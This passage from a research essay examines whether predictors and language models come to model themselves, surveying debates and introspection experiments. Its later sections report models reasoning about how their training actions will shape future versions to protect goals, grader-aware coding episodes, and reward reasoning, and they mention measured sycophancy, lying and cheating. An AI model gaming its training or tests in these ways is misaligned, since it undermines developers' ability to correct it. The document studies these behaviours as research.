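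Schmidhuber's definition also requires less than a self-aware world model does. A robot that activates its symbol for "the machine with the dented arm" whenever it passes a mirror would meet the definition even if it treated that machine as just another object in the building. Schmidhuber thinks this account keeps every essential part of the ordinary idea of consciousness, but he gives no argument for that and makes little further use of the idea. The symbol would save the same number of bits whether or not having it felt like anything.

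### One copy or two

A more precise argument came from an online discussion of the Predict-O-Matic, an imaginary prediction machine in a story by Abram Demski. In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John_Maxwell (2019) argued that such a machine would by default be a dualist about itself. Its world model might include a machine called the Predict-O-Matic that makes accurate predictions, but it would model that machine like anything else. Treating that machine as special would probably require extra code, which John_Maxwell called an "ego".

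A commenter, evhub, replied that a preference for simplicity would produce the ego without extra code. If the data contain enough information about the predictor, the predictor has to form some model of itself. It then holds its decision process twice, once as the machinery that makes predictions and once as a description in its world model. A simpler system would use the same machinery for both, and machine learning favours simple systems.

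As in the earlier example of a two-part code, suppose for illustration that a separate self-model takes S = 5,000 bits and lowers the log loss by 0.1 bits on each observation that the predictor's own behaviour helps to explain. A pointer that makes the world model run the existing machinery whenever it has to predict the predictor's behaviour takes c = 200 bits and lowers the log loss by the same amount. Sharing the machinery therefore saves S − c = 4,800 bits.

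| | Extra bits in the description | Relevant observations needed to break even | Total observations if 1 in 1,000 is relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate self-model | 5,000 | 50,000 | 50 million |
| Pointer to existing machinery | 200 | 2,000 | 2 million |

With 10,000 relevant observations, the separate self-model makes the whole description 4,000 bits longer, while the pointer makes it 800 bits shorter. So sharing can make a self-model worthwhile when the best description would otherwise not include one. The Google team's joint mixture saves bits in the same way when an agent's environment contains a copy of the agent.

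A cruder rule may start to shorten the total description sooner. If "the box on the desk is usually right" takes 50 bits to state and saves 0.05 bits per relevant observation, its savings match its length after 1,000 such observations, and the pointer doesn't give a larger net saving until 3,000.

### Running a process and knowing about it

John_Maxwell objects that training data rarely describe the predictor. Without relevant observations, even a 200-bit pointer is a waste. The objection doesn't refute evhub, who asks why such a predictor would build any model of itself, dualist or otherwise. The sharing argument applies only when the data describe the predictor.

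The two also disagree about what training keeps short. John_Maxwell says that the prediction machinery is code whose length training doesn't minimise. Expecting a predictor to model itself with little added length would then be like expecting the file compressor zip to do unusually well on its own source code because it "already knows about itself". John_Maxwell adds that people are brains but had to learn how brains work by observation. But evhub argues that both comparisons fail. A modern network isn't like fixed code, because training shapes nearly everything about how it predicts and leaves only the general design fixed. The comparison with brains fails because people have good models of themselves without having good models of their brains.

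Consider a variation on the zip example. Take three megabytes of text that gzip shortens to one megabyte, and put the text and the compressed version together in one file. Gzip shortens this file to about two megabytes, because it can't find patterns in its own output. A much shorter description contains the compressed version once, along with a program that decompresses it to recover the text. Gzip can produce the compressed version from the text, but it has no way to use that ability when its own output is part of the data. John_Maxwell is therefore right that running a process doesn't amount to knowing about it. But a compressor that could search for descriptions that call its own routines would find the saving evhub has in mind.

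John_Maxwell adds that a network would do terribly at predicting some of its own parameters from the rest. According to evhub, this is the wrong test because the network needs to predict its outputs, not its parameters.

By the end of the exchange, John_Maxwell accepts that a predictor might find itself unusually easy to model in some ways, but still denies that it would recognise the model as itself, arguing that you can save memory by assuming all staplers work alike without believing they are all the same stapler. evhub still thinks the pressure towards simplicity rules out a dualist predictor.

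Suppose two copies of the same predictor run on different desks. One shared routine predicts what both will say, so the system gets the full saving from compression, but the routine doesn't indicate which copy is making the prediction. Adding that information takes at least one more bit, which is worthwhile only if it improves some prediction. Sharing can therefore produce an accurate self-model without a self-aware world model.

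### When predictions change the data

Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, traced part of the disagreement to different assumptions about training. If developers collect all the questions and outcomes in advance, the predictor can't affect the outcomes that determine its score, so knowing "that machine is me" does little to improve that score. But if developers score it on predictions about the future, and people react to those predictions, training favours a system that takes its own influence into account, for instance by choosing predictions that come true because it made them. John_Maxwell agreed, but regarded this as closer to reinforcement learning than to the design in the post.

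A predictor can make self-fulfilling predictions without having a self-model. Vanessa Kosoy describes a world in which announcing A makes A happen 99% of the time and B the other 1%, while announcing B always makes B happen. The predictor models A as having the same probability in every round, and announces A or B at random according to its current estimate. If it announces A half the time, A happens in only 49.5% of rounds. Its estimate falls, so it announces A less often, and eventually it always announces B and is always right. It gets there without representing itself or the effect of its predictions.

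### Whether a network can share one copy

The sharing argument also assumes that a network can use the same stored information for two purposes. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) tested a simpler case in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*. They trained small transformers (250,000 to 15 million parameters) to answer questions about fictional people, such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?"

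The shortest method stores each fact once and uses the store twice, first to find a person's mother and then to find her boss. For 1,000 people with 17 relations each, the facts take about 170,000 bits, because each fact picks out one person in 1,000, which takes about 10 bits. But information passes through a transformer's layers in one direction, so once the network has found the mother, it can't go back to an earlier layer to look up her boss. It needs a second copy of the facts in later layers, which brings the total to about 340,000 bits. Memorising every two-step answer separately would take about 2.9 million bits.

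Earlier research had found that transformers can store about two bits per parameter. Johnston and colleagues used this figure to infer which method their networks had learned. The best fit was storing each fact twice, and the networks' answers to new questions also supported this. When the networks could write out the intermediate answer first, they seemed to store each fact only once. Johnston and colleagues don't consider the evidence conclusive, and they couldn't find the intermediate answers in the networks' internal activity.

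Layer order isn't the only obstacle. The experiments in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) forced a model to store the first fact in an earlier layer than the second, and it still failed to combine them when both facts were made up.

If the same limits apply to self-models, the saving depends on the question. A predictor can say how it would answer a question by answering it. To predict how people will react to its answer, it must first work out the answer and then reason about people, perhaps with much of the same machinery. It may then need a second copy of that machinery, which would eliminate the saving of 4,800 bits and raise the break-even point back to 50,000 relevant observations. Writing the answer down first would avoid the second copy. Neither experiment tested self-models, so this is a guess.

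### A predictor with no "me"

*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (Byrnes, 2019) discusses how one might deliberately build a predictor without a self-aware world model. In Byrnes's proposal, the system's world model gives no special status to the system, its parts or its effects. The system might learn from the news that a research project is using a particular supercomputer in Mexico without ever concluding that it is that project. Users would ask it for, say, the least improbable way that someone could discover a cure for cancer in the next ten years, and then try that cure themselves. Byrnes expected such a system to be safe because it couldn't plan to influence the world through outputs it didn't know it had.

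One commenter agreed that building a self-unaware system would probably be safe but said that "we have no idea how to do this". Knowing that you affect the world often helps you predict it, so a powerful enough successor to the language model GPT-2 might well discover that it affects the world. The commenter saw no way to tell in advance whether a system would remain self-unaware.

Byrnes withdrew one of the examples, in which a hypercomputer (an imaginary machine that can do uncomputable calculations) runs Solomonoff induction on the whole internet. Byrnes had thought it obvious that its world model would never contain the statement "I am a hypercomputer running Solomonoff induction". According to the correction, the hypercomputer only selects predictive programs, and it isn't obvious whether those programs are self-unaware. None of them can simulate the hypercomputer exactly, but self-awareness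 doesn't require that. Byrnes notes in the comments that a system could believe it is a predictor running on some kind of hardware without knowing any details. The intelligent beings in Christiano's argument about the universal prior would also know that someone was using their predictions.

Byrnes proposed keeping a system self-unaware by excluding information about its own processing from its world model. The alternative, removing every trace of the system's influence from the data, is very hard. A commenter who had worked with advertising data recalled a dataset that met the legal standard for anonymity, yet the company could still narrow each customer down to about three people.

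A learning algorithm can also pick up information about its hardware. Byrnes's follow-up, *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, describes a hypothetical computer that takes longer to read a 1 from memory than a 0. A learning algorithm with access to the timing would use the difference to predict the hidden bits, exploiting a fact about its own computer without having a concept of itself.

The follow-up calls self-unawareness "entirely unnecessary" and says that enforcing it might make the world model worse, because a system benefits from knowing how it came to believe something. Byrnes instead suggests choosing all the training data in advance, freezing the system after training and asking it only about worlds without advanced AI. Choosing the data in advance meets Finnveden's condition, so a predictor trained this way would gain little from identifying itself. According to a later note,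 Byrnes is no longer excited about this direction either.

A predictor may also steer people without any concept of "me". A commenter, Bunthut, imagines one that believes the box on your desk always makes whichever self-fulfilling prediction leads to the most paperclips. You ask it how likely your digital records are to survive for a century. It predicts that the box will give a low number, which will prove correct because you will then neglect the records and rely on paper. So it gives you that number, without recognizing that it is the box. Byrnes regards such a belief as a "bizarrely specific" error that a system is very unlikely to make, but the lack of a self-concept does not by itself rule it out.

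### Compression and consciousness

All these arguments concern what a system represents, not what it feels. Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2016), in *Understanding Consciousness as Data Compression*, connect compression with consciousness directly. They propose that a mind seems unified when it has compressed its experiences together so thoroughly that nobody can separate them again. They measure this by how hard it would be to edit one experience in memory, for instance to turn the smell of lemon into the smell of lavender:

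edit difficulty = the minimum, over all similar experiences z′, of C(f(z) | f(z′)) / C(f(z)).

Here f(z) is the encoded memory of the experience z, and C is Kolmogorov complexity. The numerator is the length of the shortest program that produces the actual memory when given an edited one. If the memory's shortest description is a million bits long and a 500-bit program can recover the memory from an edited version, the edit difficulty is at most 0.0005.

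Maguire and colleagues prove that no computable encoding can keep this ratio above a fixed positive level for every input. A program can take a memory, try possible experiences until it finds the one that produces that memory, and then encode a different experience. The program stays the same length as the memories get longer, so the ratio shrinks towards zero. Maguire and colleagues conclude that either people don't have integrated consciousness or our language is too weak to describe it objectively. But the proof ignores running time, so a memory that took a billion years to edit would still count as easy to edit. A brain could therefore be computable even if its memories were impossible to edit in practice.

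Maguire and colleagues don't think compression is enough for awareness. They can imagine a sophisticated compressor that has no awareness, and suggest that people also have self-models, which they develop for social reasons. It is easier to compress other people's behaviour if you think of each person as a self with motives. But other people also react to you. If you were stranded on a desert island with one other person, each of you would be trying to predict someone who was trying to predict you, so you would need a model of your own behaviour to predict theirs. Maguire and colleagues see no reason for someone who lived completely alone in a simple environment to develop a self-model.

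Schmidhuber, by contrast, argues that the agent's presence in its own data is reason enough for it to model itself. The break-even calculation suggests a compromise, in which a self-model becomes worthwhile sooner when other agents are present because a larger share of the observations is relevant to it. An agent that is alone may still have some relevant observations. The agent that kept choosing the trap was alone, and it did badly because it couldn't predict its own later behaviour.

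### Selves without short descriptions

Bennett (2026), in *No Selves, No Consciousness*, derives self-models from the demands of action and communication instead of description length. In Bennett's theory, a learner should choose the weakest rule that fits its data, which is the rule compatible with the largest number of further statements, even if another rule is shorter. Bennett describes three orders of self, each of which an agent needs for a different task:

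- A first-order self distinguishes what the agent did from what it merely observed. Formally, it is a statement that holds in every episode where the agent acted and in none where it only watched. If several statements qualify, the weakest is the self.
- A second-order self represents how a listener interprets the agent, which the agent needs in order to make itself understood.
- A third-order self lets the agent bind its future self, so that others have a reason to trust it.

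The first of these is the distinction between seeing and doing that Ortega's predictor needed in the example with the prize and the frog. For the second, Bennett proves a theorem about a speaker who must send one bit to a listener who either reads bits correctly or flips them, with equal probability. Without feedback, the speaker succeeds at most half the time. If the speaker can first send a test bit and see how the listener reads it, the speaker always succeeds.

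The speaker needs only one bit of memory, to record whether the listener flipped the test bit. If so, the speaker flips the real message. The theorem proves that the speaker must use the listener's response. Bennett infers that the speaker needs a second-order self, but calling the stored response a self is an interpretation.

The simulations have a similar limitation. They show the value of testing and commitment, but fairly simple programs could do both. In one simulation, the listener might use any of several codes. Speakers who sent two well-chosen test messages communicated successfully 93% of the time, compared with 19% for those who assumed that the code from training still applied. In another, promises that cost nothing produced no trust, while paying to give up the option of cheating produced trust in 44% of games with the shortest horizon and 95% of those with a horizon of five.

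Bennett also compared the weakest rule with the shortest one on random learning tasks. The two differed in about 31% of tasks. When all unseen constraints were equally likely, choosing the shortest rule led to an average loss of 13 bits. The weakest rule had no loss, as expected, because it is provably the best choice under that assumption. When the constraints were not equally likely, the loss was 0.2 bits for the weakest rule and 7.3 bits for the shortest.

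Bennett considers it an advantage that weakness doesn't depend on a choice of universal machine. But it does depend on a vocabulary, because the vocabulary determines which further statements there are to count. The same difficulty arose with Legg's coin.

In a doctoral thesis, Bennett (2025) claims that subjective experience begins with the first-order self, and that conscious access to information for communication begins with the second. The more cautious 2026 paper describes the selves as necessary for consciousness like ours, and acknowledges that its theorems don't give sufficient conditions for experience. For example, a robot could store one bit recording whether it turned its own wheels or someone pushed it. That bit would help predict where the robot will go next, so a compressor might well include it, but its presence gives us no reason to think the robot feels anything.

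## Evidence of self-knowledge in language models

Language models are the strongest general-purpose predictors available, so they are the best place to test whether compressors come to model themselves. They readily answer questions about themselves, such as how often they would give up a correct answer when a user objects. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), the broadest recent test, compared such answers with measured behaviour and found a correlation of only 0.04. Other experiments have found more self-knowledge, but of narrower kinds.

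An accurate self-report could have at least three sources. In pre-training, a network learns to predict a huge collection of text, and it might form a model of itself because this helps compress the data. Post-training then teaches the network to play the Assistant, the character that answers users, and self-reports may be part of that role. The network may also have learned from its training text what AI systems are usually like.

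If a language model's self-model comes from compressing text, it should already exist in the base model, which has had only pre-training. If the knowledge belongs to the Assistant, it should appear only after post-training. If it is general knowledge about AI systems, it should predict other models' behavior as well as it predicts the behavior of the model giving the answer.

### Predicting its own answers

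In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) introduced the main test for ruling out general knowledge. They trained one model to answer questions about its own hypothetical behaviour and trained a second model on the same facts about the first. If the first model still predicts its own behaviour better than the second does, it must be using information that the training examples don't contain.

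Each question was about a property of the answer a model would give. For instance, a model that would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should reply that the second character of its output would be "u". It had to reply without writing out any reasoning. Each model trained on 30,000 examples and was tested on six datasets that it had not trained on.

Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on its own behaviour, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o's. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the results. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 training examples, so more training didn't close the gap.

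Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training data included no questions about hypothetical behaviour. On prompts where GPT-4o's answers had changed, its self-predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%.

They suggest that the models simulate themselves, first working out the next word and then reading off its second character. This would be an example of the sharing argument, because the network would reuse its prediction machinery instead of storing a separate description of it. Self-simulation would also explain why the models failed to beat always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the main character of a story they would write, because a network can't compute a whole story before it outputs the first word.

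The result is weaker evidence that compression produces self-models without special training, because before that training GPT-4o scored 32.6%, about the same as always guessing the most common answer. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises the further doubt that two models with different training data or learning tendencies might each find their own habits easier to learn, without any introspection. The experiment with changed answers is harder to explain this way, because the self-prediction examples described the old behaviour.

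The same paper tested 21 open models on their knowledge of language. It found no evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model's answers to questions about sentences didn't follow its own probabilities more closely than those of a very similar model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, cites another negative result, in which models predicted their own sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random their output is) no better than they predicted other models'. By contrast, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models do have privileged access to their own behaviour, which emerges from standard training but doesn't readily transfer across models or tasks.

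### A theory of AI assistants

Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict their own habits rather than single answers. They tested nine models from six labs, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, and ran three of them with and without step-by-step reasoning. Nine sets of tests covered behaviours including sycophancy, lying under pressure and cheating on tasks. In the sycophancy test, a model had to predict how often it would abandon a correct answer in each of many exam subjects. The score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates.

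| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same, but asked about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Removing the model from the question did not make its answers less accurate. Its answers also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own (0.25 against 0.27). These results clearly favour general knowledge about AI systems over self-knowledge as the explanation. The models did have individual habits they could have known about. In some tests of how agents follow company policies, about 97% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model.

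The one consistent effect of asking about "you" rather than AI agents in general was to lower the predicted rates of harmful behaviours by 15 percentage points. A trained persona would explain this, because the Assistant is a character who behaves well and describes itself that way.

A small part of the signal may still be specific to the model. When models saw the exact questions, their self-predictions still had a correlation of 0.12 with their behaviour after Blandfort and Pawar controlled for the other models' behaviour. Some of that correlation could come from reading the questions well. The frontier models' self-reports were not significantly better than those of smaller models.

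These findings are compatible with Binder and colleagues' findings. A network can work out its next word when a question requires it, but no single computation contains how often it is sycophantic over hundreds of conversations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that this is why training can more easily teach a model to predict one answer than a general tendency. A network could therefore simulate itself for one step and still have almost no stored description of its character.

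### Habits that nobody described

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to have particular habits without describing those habits to them. Models trained to write insecure code, for instance, could then output statements such as "The code I write is insecure".

General knowledge about AI can't explain this by itself, because a model relying only on that knowledge would describe itself the same way before and after the training. A follow-up, *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), provides stronger evidence from models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning. These models described themselves as more harmful, with no examples of their behaviour in the prompt, and their descriptions shifted back after further training made them safer.

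A change of persona is a plausible explanation for the self-description. In ordinary text, a careless programmer writes bad code and also talks like someone who does. Training on the code alone could make the network play that character, including how the character describes itself. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a rank-1 adapter, about the smallest change one can make to a weight matrix, is enough to produce the effect. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, such an adapter has 8,192 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. A change that small looks more like a shift between existing characters than a new, detailed self-model.

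*Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls these untrained self-reports unreliable, and trains models to describe their learned behaviours instead. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models directly on records of their own behaviour, the models predicted that behaviour better, but the training also changed it, so the predictions partly described the models as they were before training.

### Noticing an inserted concept

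Reports about internal states are harder to check, because researchers usually don't know what the correct report would be. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoids this problem by inserting a known state. Lindsey records a network's activations (the numbers its layers pass along) as it responds to "Tell me about bread", and subtracts the average for other words. Adding the difference to the activations in another conversation inserts the concept of bread. In that conversation, Lindsey tells the model that a researcher may have injected a thought and asks whether it detects one.

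A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought and identified it, and did so before mentioning the word, since it could otherwise have inferred the concept from its own output. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the production models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection, so their true false-alarm rates are probably below 3%. Injections didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

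The written prompt was identical in both kinds of trial, so the model must have been responding to something inside the network, but that need not be a representation of its own state. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, without changing the activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. The models could not tell the prompts from injected thoughts even when "the prompt was manipulated" was one of the possible answers. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may only be detecting that something is unusual. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on Lindsey's version of Claude.

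*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) supports this reading. Its two open models gave no false alarms in 30 and 50 control trials, but they often detected an insertion and then named the wrong concept. Some information about the concept can still be recovered. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues inserted one of nine concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Identifying one of nine takes 3.17 bits, and the concepts recovered from the model carried 0.61 bits about the right one. This rose to 1.05 bits after the model had read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. The same document raised the detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false alarms, so the model's usual denial seems to reflect partly how it tends to answer, not just a failure to detect the insertion.

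### Before and after post-training

Comparisons of base and post-trained models give the most direct evidence of where self-knowledge comes from. Lindsey found that no base model reported insertions better than chance. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced this ability through the published training stages of OLMo, an open model. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the network imitates example answers, did not produce it. It appeared with direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Shuffling the preference labels removed nearly all of the effect, while training on pairs from any single subject area produced it to some extent.

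Post-training also suppresses these reports. Removing the internal direction that drives refusals from Google's Gemma 3 27B raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3%. The ability is strongest when the model answers as the Assistant, but it persists in plain text without roles.

Other tests show that base models can clearly tell which sentence's activations were disturbed. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed the activations for one of two sentences, chosen at random, and asked the model which one it was. The base version of OLMo already did better than chance, though it was at chance when asked whether a single sentence had been disturbed. In the newest study, *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026),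 base OLMo identified the right sentence out of nine 89.6% of the time.

| Test | Model | Base | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting an inserted concept | Gemma 3 27B | 39.5–41.7% hits, 42.3% false alarms | 10.8% hits, no false alarms |
| Finding the disturbed sentence out of two | OLMo 3.1 32B | better than chance | over 95% correct |
| Finding the disturbed sentence out of nine | OLMo 3 32B | 89.6% correct (chance is 11.1%) | not tested |
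| Less uncertainty when reading its own text | OLMo 3 32B | essentially absent | present |

Rubin and colleagues give good reason to doubt that the result with nine sentences is evidence for a self-model learned in pre-training. They trained a simple classifier to find the disturbed sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt. It was right 98.3% of the time at an early stage of pre-training, when the model's own answers were still at chance, and 37.2% of the time on a network with random weights. The disturbance leaves a trace because of how transformers pass information from word to word, and the model only has to learn to read that trace. The score also depends heavily on the layer, and falls to 37.7% when the disturbance is at a later one.

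The last row of the table comes from *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026). They measured how uncertain a model is about the next token while it reads text written by itself or by other models. Post-trained models with about 70 billion parameters were 0.14 to 0.58 bits per token less uncertain on their own text, while models with about 2 billion showed almost no difference. In OLMo, the effect first appeared after supervised fine-tuning, and only for text in the Assistant's turn. Later training stages extended it to other text.

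Asvin G. and Lindsey argue that pre-training gives a network no incentive to recognise its own output, because it is never exposed to the consequences of its predictions. The break-even calculation for self-models leads to the same conclusion. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) describes self-recognition as recognition of the Assistant, the character that post-training mainly shapes.

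Even so, recognition in this sense may not require a concept of self. A model's own text is unsurprising to it, and Asvin G. and Lindsey found that unsurprising text lowers uncertainty in base models too. They also found a separate mechanism behind explicit reports of authorship. Llama 3.1 70B could often detect when someone else had written the start of its answer, apparently by comparing those words with the ones it had been going to write. Altering the stored record of its intended words reversed its judgment about who had written the text.

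Together, the comparisons are evidence against the idea that compressing ordinary text gives a network much of a self-model. They don't weaken the sharing argument, which applies only when the predictor's own behaviour helps to explain the data. Post-training may supply such data, so a persona taught after pre-training doesn't rule out a self-model learned by compression. Except for Lindsey's, the comparisons also rely on open models with at most about 70 billion parameters, which are well behind the frontier.

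### What nobody has measured

None of these experiments tests whether self-knowledge saves bits. One could find the part of a network that encodes this knowledge, disable it, and measure how much the log loss rises on text that depends on the network's own behaviour. Comparing this rise with the rise on other text, and with the effect of disabling other parts of the same size, would give a first estimate of how many bits the self-model saves.

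The tests also don't establish what "I" refers to in a model's answers. It could be the network, the Assistant or the copy running in one conversation, and an accurate prediction about the Assistant would score equally well in each case. Lindsey explicitly leaves aside whether any of this involves experience. Most of the tests ask the model about itself, so they can't show whether it would use that knowledge unprompted.

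### Reasoning about its own training

In October 2026 the safety lab Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, occasionally reasoned unprompted about how its actions during training would shape future models. The model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

The model could have learned how training works from public text. But to apply those facts to its own next action, it has to treat "the model in training" as itself, as a self-aware world model does. Post-training is a likely source of this habit. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai scaled up the previous version's fine-tuning recipe, which uses reinforcement learning on tasks in simulated workspaces. In that setting, a model's actions affect what it becomes. The written reasoning alone doesn't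 prove that these thoughts determined what the model did.

Fornasiere and colleagues quote a September 2026 Anthropic report stating that most long coding episodes were "grader aware" at the start of reinforcement learning. OpenAI observed elaborate reasoning about tests and rewards by the end of a training run focused on capabilities. It warns that a model reasoning this way can understand its situation but draw the wrong conclusion from it. For example, a model may correctly identify a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions, yet conclude that following every instruction will earn the reward.
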